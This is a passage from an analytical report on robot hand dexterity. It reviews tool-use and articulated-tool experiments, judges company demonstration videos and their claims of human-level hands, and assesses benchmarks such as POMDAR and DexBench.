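where *o₁* to *o₄* are the positions of four points fixed to the tool, and *g₁* to *g₄* are the positions those points should reach. Taking the largest of the four gaps means that a tool in the right place but at the wrong angle still counts as far from its goal. After the hand has lifted the tool, the main part of the reward is

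*r* = max(*m* − *d*, 0) + *b*

where *m* is the smallest distance so far for the current goal, and *b* is a large bonus for reaching it (zero until then). The policy therefore earns points only for getting closer than before, and can't collect them by holding the tool still near the goal.

On the real robot, a camera tracks the tool's pose 30 times a second. When all four points are within 2 centimetres of their goals, the program moves on to the next pose. The team ran each of 24 tasks five times, for a total of 120 runs, using 12 tools of six types. Each run's score is the share of poses the tool reached before the run ended.

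| Tool | Average share of the path completed | Runs that completed the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Hammer | 89% | 13 of 20 |
| Marker | 79% | 14 of 20 |
| Spatula | 76% | 9 of 20 |
| Brush | 74% | 10 of 20 |
| Screwdriver | 58% | 4 of 20 |

Over 120 runs, the robot completed 79% of the path on average, and it finished the whole path in 70 runs. This is good evidence of transfer, since neither the tools nor the paths were in the training data. The results for single tasks are much less certain, because even five successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 48%, at the 95% confidence level.

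The policy did best with the erasers because the hand only had to pick them up and slide them across a whiteboard. It did worst with the screwdrivers because the fingers had to turn the tool to its working position and then keep spinning it. The most common cause of failure was the camera losing track of the tool (44% of failures), often because the fingers hid it. Dropping the tool caused 35%, and failing to finish turning it in the hand caused 18%. After a drop, the policy usually tried to pick the tool up again, and could do so if the tool was still within reach and visible to the camera.

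Kedia and colleagues also tested whether the finger movements were necessary. When a brush started in a convenient position, the robot completed 61% of a sweeping path by moving only its arm with a fixed grip, compared with 98% using the full policy. When the brush first had to turn 90 degrees, the robot completed 11% with a fixed grip and 83% with the full policy. With a fixed grip, the planned turn drove the arm into the table.

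The hammer results depended heavily on weight. The robot completed the path in 9 of 10 runs with a 36-gram 3D-printed hammer, but in 4 of 10 with a 331-gram rubber mallet. Neither is suitable for driving nails. An ordinary claw hammer often weighs more than 500 grams, and at the same speed a 500-gram hammer has about 14 times the kinetic energy of the printed one.

The robot didn't have to swing quickly either. The program waits for the tool to reach each pose before it shows the next one, so a slow run can score as well as a fast one. The control settings also limit each joint to about 86 degrees a second. Allowing slow runs is reasonable for wiping a whiteboard, but a slow hammer won't drive a nail even if it follows the right path.

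The tolerance allows the path to be off by 2 centimetres, which is enough to miss a nail. It also lets the handle tilt by up to about 16 degrees. If a hammer's head is 15 centimetres from the middle of the handle, that tilt would move it about 4 centimetres off course. A robot could therefore tap the wood beside the nail three times and get full marks. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that following the path doesn't guarantee that the robot will complete the task, especially when it takes a lot of force.

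### Pliers, tongs and other tools with joints

Pliers are harder to handle than a hammer in one respect, because the fingers have to hold the tool and work its joint at the same time. The force that closes the handles can also push the pliers out of the hand.

*MANA* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from computer animation, in which an artist draws a character's key poses and then fills in the movement between them. In the paper's system, Mana, a user spends less than a minute marking the parts of a 3D model that the fingers should work, such as the handles of a pair of pliers. Software generates many possible grips on those parts, with the pliers open and closed, and a planning program plots how the hand can reach each grip without hitting anything. Reinforcement learning then fills in the short movements in which the fingers press on the tool, since these are the hardest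 to plan. The successful simulated movements become training examples for the policy that runs on the real hand.

The team tested an Allegro Hand, fitted with soft, flattened fingertips they had designed for thin handles, on two examples each of tongs, pliers, clothespins and syringes. For each tool, they ran ten trials each of picking it up, opening it and closing it, or, for syringes, picking it up and pushing the plunger. Success rates ranged from 50% to 80% and averaged about 70%. Replaying the simulated movements without camera corrections worked 0% to 70% of the time.

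A person who had practised teleoperating the hand for an hour succeeded at most 30% of the time with the tongs and never with the clothespins or syringes. The main reason is that the teleoperation system controls the positions of the fingers but does not directly control how hard they press. As in the catching experiment, the interface therefore accounts for part of Mana's advantage over the operator.

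Each of these trials began with the hand already in a good position for that step, so mistakes in one step couldn't affect the next. Yin and colleagues also ran four whole tasks, in which the robot picked up a tool and used it on something. It succeeded in 5 to 7 of 10 attempts at each. The robot controlled its fingers autonomously, but after it had lifted the tool, a person steered the wrist by teleoperation because the robot could not see well enough to line the tool up with, for example, a wire half a millimetre thick.

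The hand was also weak. The tools in the tests took 3 to 7 newtons of force to operate, and the hand could not operate stiffer ones that needed more than 10, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. Because it is roughly twice the size of a human hand, it had to hold the tools with its fingertips, whereas a person could have gripped them with the whole hand.

In *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools with Dexterous Robot Hands with Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025), Atar, Huang and colleagues had earlier reported a 100% success rate with five tools: tongs, pliers, a stapler, a surgical clamp and an instrument for keyhole surgery. Their figure is higher because the test was easier. The robot started with the tool in its hand, and if it couldn't find a stable grip, a person set one by teleoperation. The team also fitted the tools with attachments to suit the robot's hand, which was 1.4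 times the size of a human one. They tested each tool about ten times, and ten successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%.

Readings from touch sensors and the motors improved results only with the clamp and the pliers, the two tools that were harder to control. A policy trained only in simulation succeeded in 20% of runs with the clamp and 30% with the pliers. Further training on fewer than 50 successful runs on the real robot, with only joint positions as input, raised these rates to 90% and 70%. Adding the touch and motor readings raised both to 100%. With the tongs, stapler and keyhole instrument, the robot succeeded every time under all three conditions.

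"Success" meant that the tool stayed open or closed when the program commanded it to. The pliers didn't have to grip anything, and the stapler didn't have to staple. Atar and colleagues mention scissors as an example of what their system can handle but give no success rate for them. Opening and closing scissors is also much easier than cutting along a line. As with Mana, the success rates don't account for how quickly the robot worked.

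### The rest of the carpenter's job

Together, these experiments measured whether a robot can pick up a tool, turn it in the hand, move it along a given path and work its joint. They did not measure other skills a carpenter uses to drive a nail, such as choosing between a light hammer and a heavy one. In the experiments, people chose the tool and put it in front of the robot or in its hand. They also decided which part of the tool the fingers should use, and either recorded the tool's path in advance or steered the robot's wrist.

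A carpenter usually holds the nail with the other hand for the first few taps, then moves the fingers away and hits harder. After each blow, the carpenter can see whether the nail has gone in and is still straight, and adjusts the next one. Kedia and colleagues' robot follows a fixed series of poses, so it swings three times even if the nail is flush after the first blow or still sticking out after the third.

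Researchers too find it difficult to judge the work done with a tool, and most score the movement instead. *DexSim2Real* (2026) counts tool use as successful if the position is within 2 centimetres of the target. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 82% success on 1,831 simulated tasks, some of which involve tools, but allows errors of up to 15 centimetres and 40 degrees.

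Experiments can score the work itself. For pouring, *DexSim2Real* weighs the result and requires the robot to transfer at least 70% of the contents. A similar test of hammering would measure how far each blow drives the nail, how many nails bend and how long the robot takes, then compare the robot with a person using the same hammer and board.

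## Company demonstrations and claims of human-level hands

Companies tend to film robots doing whole jobs, which laboratory tests leave out. In 2026 they released videos of robots cooking a meal, embroidering silk and changing a drill bit, and several said their robots' hands matched human ones. Their announcements seldom include the figures a research paper would report, especially how often the robot failed.

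### Genesis AI's GENE-26.5

Genesis AI made the broadest claim. In a May 2026 press release, its chief executive, Zhou Xian, said that robots could now "do what only human hands could, and do it reliably, at scale". In a technical post published at the same time, the company was more cautious, describing GENE-26.5 as a push "towards human-level capability" and the present level as "near-human".

The cooking clip lasts four minutes and covers more than 20 steps. The robot cracks an egg with one hand, turns a tomato with one hand while cutting it with the other, and braces the knife against the chopping board to move the pieces. In the laboratory clip, it fits a tip to a pipette, moves liquid from a beaker to a tube, screws on a cap one centimetre wide, and nudges a small button to open a centrifuge. The robot also does wire harnessing, a car manufacturing job in which it gathers loose cables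 into a bundle and wraps them in tape.

The robot uses two hands for the Rubik's Cube, which Genesis AI considers even more demanding than using one because the arms have to work together. But a second hand can also hold the cube steady while the first turns a face, whereas OpenAI's single hand had to do both.

The clips apparently show a different hand from the company's new one, although the press release leaves the opposite impression. It says that the company's own hardware "exactly matches the human hand", and the Forbes columnist John Koetsier, in *These Robot Hands Can Literally Make You An Egg Scramble Breakfast*, credited the cooking to this new hand. According to the technical post, however, GENE-26.5 still runs on other hardware and the new hand is "the next step".

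Genesis AI's press release also lists "playing the piano at a human level" among the model's skills, but a separate policy, trained in simulation, played the piano. The company says it included the piece to test its control system, "and for fun". Notebookcheck's *Amazing fine motor control* gives the speed as around 130 keystrokes a minute. If that figure is right, the rate is only about two a second, which is slow for a performance the company calls "ultra-fast".

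Genesis AI gave some success rates in an interview with Business Insider. According to Notebookcheck's account of the interview, many individual steps work 90% to 95% of the time, but the hardest ones, such as cracking an egg with one hand or moving sliced tomato with a knife, work only 50% to 60%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with "reliably". If a meal consists of 18 ordinary steps and those two hard ones, and any failure spoils it, the robot would complete between 4% and 14% of its meals, and the company would need 7 to 27 attempts, on average, to film one success. The true rate may well be higher, since some steps are probably easier than assumed here and the robot may be able to retry others. For example, it can pick up a dropped whisk, but it can't undo a mistake in cracking an egg.

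The robot's speed is more impressive. The clips play at real speed, and Genesis AI estimates that the robot works at 60% to 70% of a person's pace. By that estimate, a person would need roughly two and a half minutes for the four-minute cooking routine. The Physical Intelligence robot was much further from human speed on household chores.

Genesis AI says it chose its tasks to test precision, timing, the variety and coordination of contacts between hand and object, and tool use. It did not list reliability or transfer. The company studied transfer mainly in simulation, where it varied the lighting, backgrounds and objects. Each data point covered 200 set-ups, and the whole study would have taken 2,700 hours on real robots. It found that models trained on more data did better in unfamiliar conditions. This is encouraging, but it matters only if success in the simulator predicts success on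 a robot. Genesis AI left the evidence for that to a later release.

### Hands from 1X, Agilink, Boston Dynamics and Honda

In July 2026, 1X unveiled new hands for NEO, its humanoid home robot. Like Genesis AI, 1X makes claims of varying strength. It first says the hands have "near human-level dexterity", then says they "match or exceed human performance in fine manipulation". It lists tasks such as picking coins out of a wallet, zipping a jacket, sorting grapes by colour and plugging in a USB-C charger.

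Each 1X hand has 22 degrees of freedom in the fingers and palm and three in the wrist. Motors in the forearm pull the joints through tendons. The motors have so little gearing that a push on a finger moves them too, which lets the hand measure how hard something is pressing on it. Sensors in the skin also detect sideways force, an early sign that a glass is slipping. 1X says that the hand can position itself to within 0.2 millimetres and wash itself under a tap.

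All of this describes the hand's potential, in Liconti and colleagues' sense, not its performance. 1X reports no test comparing the hands with a person on the same task. According to humanoid.guide's *NEO Gets New Hands* (2026), nobody outside the company has verified the specifications, and none of the numbers is unprecedented, though few hands combine them all.

The demonstrations that impressed journalists mostly showed speed. Koetsier based his praise in *This Robot Might Have The Best Hands Of Any Humanoid Ever* on real-time video that 1X showed him. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) reports that Wired got an early look and called the fingers "freaky fast", but argues that speed matters less than whether the hand can feel what it is holding. Older NEO videos show different hands, so they can't be used to judge the new ones.

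Agilink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, asked Fu Xianghong, a master of Suzhou embroidery, to train its hand. According to New Atlas, the hand splits a silk thread into finer strands, using one finger to separate them while the others keep the thread taut, and then threads a needle and stitches. Silk is a good test of gentle force because a strand snaps if pulled too hard and tangles if pulled too softly. The fingertips contain optical sensors that track how a soft surface deforms, and Agilink says they can detect a change of 0.08 millimetres.

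It is unclear what "train" means here. Fu may have recorded examples to train a policy that tracks the thread visually and reacts to it, which would be a remarkable advance in autonomous dexterity. The hand may instead have replayed a fixed set of movements, or a person may have controlled it during filming. Either of these would mainly show that Agilink builds precise hardware.

Boston Dynamics makes a more modest claim about the new hand for Atlas, its humanoid robot. The company says it designed the previous hands to grasp objects and the new ones to manipulate them, according to Metro Libre's *Boston Dynamics muestra la nueva mano de su robot humanoide Atlas*. The hand has three fingers with three degrees of freedom each and a thumb with four, 13 in total, up from seven. It is about the size of a large human hand and is meant for tools with triggers, such as drills, grinders and nail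 guns.

In the video, Atlas holds a drill, pulls its trigger and changes the bit. Infobae's *Este robot humanoide mueve las manos como un humano* (2026) reports that a person teleoperated the robot throughout. Using a drill is still demanding, because some fingers have to hold the handle steady while another pulls the trigger. The clip shows that a hand with four digits can do this when a person controls it. Boston Dynamics hopes to make such work autonomous by training policies in simulation.

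Honda makes a similar claim to 1X's on an undated product page, *Multi-Fingered Hand*. It says the hand has reached a practical level where it can "work like a human", and shows it threading a needle, tightening a small screw and cutting with scissors. Honda also calls it "the only hand realized at human scale", although Genesis AI advertises a hand that exactly matches a person's in size. Honda does report durability, which matters for factory use, saying the hand has completed more than 450,000 cycles, 24,000 of them while lifting a five-kilogram weight.

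The table compares what is known about the five companies' videos. "Not disclosed" means the information is in neither the company's announcement nor the coverage named above.

| | Genesis AI | 1X | Agilink | Boston Dynamics | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Autonomous, with a separate program choosing the Rubik's Cube moves | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Teleoperated | Not disclosed |
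| Playback speed | Real speed | Real speed in the video shown to Koetsier; otherwise not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Cuts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Number of attempts | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Success rate | 90–95% on many steps, 50–60% on the hardest | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
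| Objects changed between attempts | In simulated tests; not disclosed for the clips | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Outside testers | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; Wired had an early look | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

1X, Agilink and Honda have not said whether the robots in their clips were autonomous. That doesn't necessarily mean they used teleoperation, but autonomy is a major selling point, so a company that has achieved it has strong reason to say so, as Genesis AI did. Until the other three companies claim autonomy, their clips are best treated as evidence about hardware.

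### How a true video can mislead

A company can give a false impression without faking anything, most easily by filming several attempts and publishing the best one. A robot that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average to produce a perfect clip, and that clip will look the same as one from a robot that never fails. In Genesis AI's egg demonstration, for example, the robot failed close to half the time, but someone who saw only the video would have had no reason to guess this.

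A company can also arrange the scene to suit the robot. In an earlier Boston Dynamics video, *Atlas Gets a Grip*, the robot used simple claws with one moving finger to pick up and throw heavy objects. Popular Science's *Boston Dynamics’s bipedal robots can throw heavy objects now* says the minute-long sequence "required a bit of staging". Staging can remove much of the difficulty. The Next Web notes that factory grippers usually work with parts that are always in exactly the same place, whereas objects at home may be wet, half hidden or oddly shaped. If someone lays out a kitchen the same way before every take, the robot doesn't have to handle objects in unpredictable positions.

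Viewers may also mistake training on one task for a general ability, and assume that a robot that can lift a refrigerator could lift a washing machine too. When Boston Dynamics taught Atlas to lift a refrigerator, its engineers first made an animation of that move, then rewarded the policy for staying close to it. The company explained this, but viewers could not tell it from the video alone. Genesis AI's cooking routine likewise took several hundred recorded movement sequences, according to Notebookcheck.

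This kind of training is less of a problem if it is quick. Boston Dynamics wants to teach Atlas new behaviours in as little as a day, though the refrigerator task took somewhat longer. A day of training would be practical for a factory that needs the same movement for years, but not for a household, where new tasks come up all the time.

Teleoperation can mislead viewers even more, because they may credit the robot with its operator's judgment. The best-known case is Tesla's 2024 event, where the Optimus robots were apparently teleoperated. 1X's NEO is a milder case, because the company is open about using remote operators. Fortune (2025) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a test run with a Wall Street Journal reporter. 1X sells this help as "Expert Mode", in which an employee wearing a headset guides the robot through chores it does not know. But a short, uncaptioned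 clip of NEO doing those chores would look the same as autonomous housework.

### What a video can prove

Even a carefully chosen clip proves that a movement is possible. If nobody has ever seen a robot hand split a silk thread, one real success shows that the motors, joints and fingertips are good enough for the task. That is useful even if a person was controlling the hand, because engineers can then concentrate on the control policy. For the same reason, Boston Dynamics' video is decent support for its decision to leave out the little finger.

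A single success is almost no evidence of reliability. Even if a company films only one attempt and it works, the true success rate could be as low as 2.5%, at the 95% confidence level. A long uncut run is much better evidence, because a robot that fails one time in ten would get through 100 repetitions without a failure only about once in 38,000 tries. The long production runs published by the robot companies Figure and DYNA therefore deserve more weight than most clips. Genesis AI's four minutes of cooking would also be stronger evidence if the company stated that it had filmed them in one take.

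A live visit rules out video cuts and altered speed, but not scripting or remote control. At a Hong Kong trade show, New Atlas staff were impressed by a band in which humanoid robots with hands made by LinkerBot, a Chinese company, played the piano and drums. However, robots can play a song by repeating fixed movements. Guests at Tesla's event stood next to the robots and could still have been misled. A visitor learns more by asking who is in control, as the Wall Street Journal's test of NEO shows, and by changing part of the demonstration. For example, a visitor could bring Genesis AI's robot a carton of eggs from a different shop and ask it to crack all twelve.

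Demonstrations are also more convincing when an outsider chooses the task. The roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges and told Scientific American that robots had completed almost all of them within three months, including ones he had expected to take a year or more. Physical Intelligence's videos of these challenges are therefore harder to dismiss than clips of tasks a company chose itself.

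Any of the five companies could report its failures and test conditions in a caption. The ETH Zurich team whose robot hand walks on its fingertips disclosed this kind of information about its work, which used a hand that anyone can buy. ScienceAlert's *This Robotic Hand Walks on Its Fingers Like Thing* reports that the hand pressed the correct key in 29 of 32 consecutive attempts. When it failed to get up after a fall, it was because its fingers had caught on one another. The team also disclosed that a person chose the hand's moves in a computer game and that the hand pressed the keys without seeing them.

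### Are any robot hands doing routine work?

Tyler Habowski, a co-founder of the hand maker Kyber Labs, told Koetsier in spring 2026 that "there are literally zero robot hands deployed right now doing routine work."

Habowski has an interest in saying this. Kyber Labs plans to put cheaper hands into narrow jobs first and improve them from there, so its pitch depends on the claim that more ambitious rivals have not got beyond demonstration videos. But others have reached a similar view. According to an October article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted by the journalist Dave Lee (2026) in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, hands that pack everything into a human shape are, for now, good only for research and demos because they tend to be fragile, expensive or both. Alberto Rodriguez of Boston Dynamics told the magazine that many current designs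 sacrifice reliability and ease of manufacture, though he too represents a company with a simpler hand.

The sales figures do not refute Habowski, because they do not show how the hands are used. humanoid.guide reports that Agilink claimed in June 2026 to have shipped more than 8,000 hands. If 1% of those were doing routine work, there would be at least 80 counterexamples, but Agilink's figure also includes any hands that may have gone to universities, other robot companies or trade-show robots. 1X had built hundreds of its new hands by July but had not yet started selling them to households.

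The answer also depends on what counts as a robot hand. If grippers count, Habowski is wrong, since factories have used them for years. If the term covers only hands with several jointed fingers, the most likely counterexamples are humanoids in factories, such as Figure's. Even a hand used regularly in a factory might not show much autonomous dexterity. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that the large majority of industrial robots in use follow scripted or teleoperated routines.

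The evidence therefore can't establish Habowski's claim of "literally zero", because one hand in one factory would disprove it. A weaker claim is more plausible: in spring 2026, very few robots with fingered hands, if any, were doing regular work that depended on autonomous finger skill. 1X planned to start delivering NEO to homes later that year. Regular housework by those robots would count against Habowski's claim, but it would count against the weaker one only if no remote operator was guiding the hands.

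## Standard tests of robot hands

1X says that its new hands match or exceed human performance in fine manipulation, but nobody can compare this with a rival's claim because hand makers have no common test. Researchers have the same problem. Liconti and colleagues compared two *Nature Communications* papers, each on a different robot hand. One has "human-level functions" in its title. The only measurement in both papers was the space the fingers can reach.

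A test of a hand also has to separate the hand's performance from that of the policy controlling it. Testers usually do this by having a person teleoperate the hand, but the score then also depends on the operator and the interface.

### Pegs, blocks and lists of movements

Therapists have used timed tests of hand function for decades. In the Box and Block test, a person practices for 15 seconds, then has one minute to carry one-inch cubes over a divider from a supply of 150, according to *Validity and reliability of the Box and Block Test*, a study of people with schizophrenia.

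In the Nine-Hole Peg Test, a person uses one hand to put nine pegs, each 6.4 millimetres thick, into a board and take them out again. Healthy adults aged 20 to 24 need about 18 seconds with their dominant hand and 20 with the other, according to *Strength–Endurance Training Reduces Tremor Severity and Improves Manual Dexterity*. Two examiners who time the same person get almost identical results.

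Robotics has no tests as well established as these clinical ones, but they don't carry over well to machines. A patient who is slow at moving pegs may also struggle with buttons and keys, because one injury or illness often affects many hand skills at once. Robots' skills aren't linked this way, so an engineer could build a device that moves pegs faster than anyone but can do nothing else. A simple gripper can complete the Box and Block test by moving its arm, and it needn't put the blocks down carefully, because under the rules in *Abnormal Pressure Pain, Touch Sensitivity, Proprioception, and Manual Dexterity*, a block that crosses the divider and then falls on the floor still counts.

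Roboticists therefore turned to lists of finger movements. In 1984 J. M. Elliott and K. J. Connolly sorted the ways people move an object within one hand into 13 patterns. The fingers move together in some patterns, such as squeezing a dropper or writing with a pen, and take turns in others, such as walking the fingers along a pencil to hold it nearer the tip.

The GRASP taxonomy, which Thomas Feix and colleagues published in 2016, lists 33 stable one-handed grasps for holding an object still. It classifies them by which parts of the hand press against each other, which fingers act as a unit and where the thumb goes. Wrapping the hand around a thick cylinder is one type, and holding a pair of scissors is another.

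Hand makers often report how many of the 33 grasps their hand can form, but this number is now of little use. In the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, Pei (2026) found that cheap hands now routinely form all 33, including one with parts that cost less than $400. Another hand also forms every grasp, but its peak fingertip force averages only 2.14 newtons, about the weight of 220 grams, so it could grip a saucepan handle correctly and still be unable to lift the pan.

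### Three earlier benchmarks

*The Elliott and Connolly Benchmark* (Coulson, Li and colleagues, 2021) turned the 13 movement patterns into a test in which the fingers have to move the object without help from the arm, the wrist or a table. The team's own hand, the CMU Foam Hand III, completed 10 of the 13 patterns. It beat the human reference on several of them, and so reached human level on those movements in the narrowest sense of the term.

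This benchmark does not test whether a hand can simply hold things. Liconti and colleagues add that many of the test objects have become hard to buy, and that the cameras usually track an object by tags that the fingers can hide.

*50 Benchmarks for Anthropomorphic Hand Function-based Dexterity Classification and Kinematics-based Hand Design* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a broader test. Its 50-task checklist includes many of the GRASP types, a set of thumb positions and a few movements within the hand. The thumb positions come from the Kapandji test, in which a patient touches a series of points on the fingers and palm with the tip of the thumb. Most tasks are pass or fail, so a hand that barely keeps hold of a ball gets the same mark as one that holds it firmly. Laboratories can also choose their own objects, so a score of 40 out of 50 with light foam shapes may be a weaker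 result than 35 with steel ones.

The Dexterity Test Board uses a fixed set of objects and records the time. It has 24 tasks with pegs, screws, nuts and spring-loaded puzzles, on a board that a motor can turn while the hand works. Its designers adapted the tasks from existing dexterity tests and industrial work, not from a list of hand movements. Liconti and colleagues consider this a weaker foundation, and it does make a bad score harder to interpret. If a hand fails to put a nut on a bolt, the hand's designer still has to work out which finger movement it lacks.

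### How POMDAR works

In April 2026 Liconti and colleagues published a benchmark, POMDAR, along with the experiment in which they locked some joints of the ORCA hand. POMDAR has 18 tasks, and a laboratory can make all the equipment on an ordinary 3D printer and clamp it to a table. The tasks come from the two taxonomies. Sixteen of the 33 grasps in one taxonomy occur within the movement patterns in the other, so many tasks test a grasp and a movement together.

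| Group | Objects or movements | What the hand has to do | Full marks for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical | Wheel, stick, ball | Twist the object from side to side to get past notches while pulling it up a rod | Passing every notch |
| Horizontal | Scissors, chopsticks, squeeze, palmar, pinch | Work the object with the fingers while moving it along a rail with tighter and tighter curves | Clearing every curve |
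| Continuous rotation | Screw, stick, wheel, geared spinner | Keep turning the object in the same direction | One full turn |
| Grasping | Wheel, ball, disc, three cylinders | Pick the object up, turn it and put it in a slot | Completing the move (half marks for lifting the object and then dropping it) |

The rods and rails let the object move only in the intended way. Without them, an operator could turn a stick by letting it tip under its own weight, bracing it against the palm or swinging the robot's arm. In most tasks, the arm stays still or moves along a single line.

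This shows what the fingers contributed, but it also rules out tricks that people often use. Someone turning a pen around may push it against the table, but a robot hand that is good at this gets no credit for it. The scaffolds also make the tasks easier in one respect, because a rod supports an object that the fingers are holding badly, so Liconti and colleagues left them out of the grasping tasks.

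For the human reference, six people did each task three times, knowing only where the object had to start and finish. All six used their right hands, although one was left-handed. This probably made little difference. In the peg test, people are about 10% slower with their non-dominant hand, so one person using that hand would raise the average time of the six by less than 2%.

Differences in practice matter more. Ten volunteers who tried the Dexterity Test Board got significantly faster over three rounds. The six people tested in POMDAR had only three attempts at each task, whereas the ORCA hand's operator practised each task five times before the 20 recorded attempts. With as much practice as the operator, the six people would probably have performed better, making their results harder for the robot hand to match.

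### What a POMDAR score means

Liconti and colleagues score each task as

score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed

Correctness is scored from 0 to 1. For example, a hand that clears two of the three curves in the chopsticks task gets 0.67. Speed is the average human time divided by the robot's time, so a hand that completes a task as fast as the average person scores 1.

A hand that finishes every task scores at least 0.80, however slow it is. If it takes twice as long as a person, its speed is 0.5 and it scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. The Physical Intelligence robot took four to ten times as long as a person on most of its household chores. A hand that slow would score between 0.82 and 0.85 if it finished everything.

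A very slow hand can therefore score near 1. Liconti and colleagues describe the score as a measure of throughput, but throughput usually means the work done per hour, and a hand at a tenth of human speed does a tenth as much.

They chose the weights because robots still find it so hard to move objects within the hand that finishing a task reliably matters more than finishing it quickly. That is a good reason for comparing today's robot hands this way, since many of them can't finish the tasks at all, but it doesn't justify treating the score as a distance from human ability. The Dexterity Test Board also combines success with speed but lets the tester set the weights. With equal weights, the hand at half human speed would score 0.75 and the one at a tenth of human speed would score 0.55.

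The speed term also has no upper limit, and Liconti and colleagues intend scores above 1 to mean superhuman performance. But a hand could score zero on a fifth of the tasks and still average 1 by doing the others 2.25 times as fast as people. No hand is close to this yet. Publishing correctness and speed as separate numbers would solve both problems.

### What the ORCA hand could and couldn't do

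Testing the four versions of the ORCA hand, which had 5, 7, 11 and 16 degrees of freedom, took about 25 hours. Even the simplest version, with a thumb and index finger, could pick up all six objects in the grasping test. Extra fingers mostly gave a steadier hold on the small objects and let the hand move the large ones faster.

The continuous rotation tasks were the hardest group. The stick and the wheel hang from a clutch that holds them in place while the fingers regrip. Even the full hand could not turn them reliably. The screw and the geared spinner were easier because they require fewer joints and the hand can briefly let go without losing progress.

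Despite this failure, the ORCA hand may still be mechanically able to keep an object turning. Trained policies have turned objects repeatedly in other robot hands, and in Yin and colleagues' experiment with tongs and syringes, a policy did far better than a practised operator using the same hand. Liconti and colleagues attribute the failure to the hand and the teleoperation system together. A teleoperated score is best read as a minimum for what the hand can do, because a better glove or a good policy might achieve more with the same hand.

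POMDAR also leaves out movements that depend on momentum or force, such as pushing, tossing and flipping. A hand would get no points for flicking a pen around its thumb and catching it. The score doesn't measure how hard the fingers can press either, so a weak hand can do well if it can move the light printed parts.

The objects suit a hand of human size and shape. Liconti and colleagues merged some tasks to avoid penalizing hands with fewer fingers, but they accept that unusual designs may still score lower. Such scoring is fair for measuring how well a robot could use things made for people, but less fair to a three-fingered hand that does the same factory job in its own way.

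The more serious problem for a standard is that two laboratories can't safely compare their scores. The same ORCA hand scored lower when the operator used a headset instead of a glove, and Liconti and colleagues warn that their results may not be comparable with those from other teleoperation systems. They suggest replacing the operator with trained policies, and have built a simulated version of the test for this purpose. That would remove differences between operators, but a laboratory with more computing power or a better training method might get a higher score from the same hand.

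Other laboratories also need the designs. A month after the paper came out, the project's web page offered a browser simulation but still marked the design files and code as "soon".

### Calls for a shared standard

Ryu and colleagues made the most prominent call for a common test in a June 2026 World Economic Forum article. Their company, RLWRLD, develops AI for robot hands, and the article promotes the company's benchmark, DexBench. They started with the work that customers in factories, warehouses and service businesses need done, and asked what skills it requires.

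Each of the five kinds of dexterity, from finding a grip that holds to recovering when a step fails, corresponds to a way robots fail. For example, a robot that doesn't sense force properly may line up a plug correctly but not notice that it hasn't clicked into place. A second scale rates how hard the object is to see and control, from rigid parts to soft or unpredictable materials. A stiff cardboard box and a damp shirt would therefore get different ratings, even if folding them took similar hand movements.

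Ryu and colleagues divide manipulation into 18 "atomic tasks" and combine these into about 80 cases, which they say cover the large majority of manipulation in manufacturing, logistics and service. If they are right, a short test could stand in for thousands of jobs, but the article gives no data to support the claim and reports no robot results.

If the claim holds up, DexBench would be more useful to a factory than POMDAR, because a manager who needs connectors plugged in cares more about whether a robot can do that than whether it can twist a wheel on a rod. DexBench would be less useful to a hand designer because it tests the whole robot. Even with an excellent hand, a robot may fail to recover from a mistake because its policy is poor.

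RLWRLD's chief executive, Junghee Ryu, told R&D World that without a benchmark "we can't communicate with our clients" (*Nvidia-backed robotics startup RLWRLD targets dexterous labor worth trillions*). The article lists several large companies that have begun to endorse RLWRLD's benchmark, DexBench, including Lotte, SK Telecom and CJ Logistics, and Digital Today reports that Nvidia will help develop it. Rival robot makers may still be reluctant to use a competitor's benchmark. Ryu and colleagues say that DexBench is open to all and concede that it will be meaningful only if others adopt it.

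Public bodies have worked on the problem for longer. In 2018, a working group led by NIST, the US government's measurement institute, published a draft on testing robot hands, meant as material for future standards. Six Degrees of Robotics' *Robot Dexterity Has a Benchmarking Problem* (June 2026) reports that robotics has plenty of safety standards but still few standard test methods for manipulation. The article follows COMPARE, a community backed by the US National Science Foundation that is trying to work out what must be in place before a standard can be written.

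Part of the difficulty is that two laboratories may not mean the same thing by "grasp" or "success". If one counts a grasp when the object leaves the table and the other only after the hand has held it for ten seconds, their success rates aren't comparable. Makers also count joints differently. Pei notes that some include every joint and others only those that the hand can move independently, so the same widely used hand has either 12 degrees of freedom or 6.

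Repeating another laboratory's result is harder still. A second team has to assemble the same equipment, get it to work and then obtain the same numbers. Six Degrees of Robotics calls the last step the most difficult. Small samples add to the difficulty. Pei found that papers on dexterous hands typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, with no margin of error. If one hand succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and another in 11, the difference could easily be due to chance.

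Touch sensors pose a separate problem because they record different physical quantities in different formats. Customers hesitate to adopt them because they can't compare or combine the data. It is encouraging that researchers, companies and funders at a COMPARE meeting all named the lack of a common format as a gap, but choosing one will be much harder.

Pei proposes starting with a standard datasheet for hands. It would list the number of independently driven joints, how the other joints depend on them, the peak and continuous force at the fingertips, the resolution of the touch sensors, and the conditions of any endurance test. Makers could adopt it soon because they wouldn't first have to agree on what dexterity is. But a datasheet describes a hand's potential, so Pei also wants tests that combine thumb reach, fingertip force, turning objects in the hand and using tools, and that can still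 distinguish between good hands.

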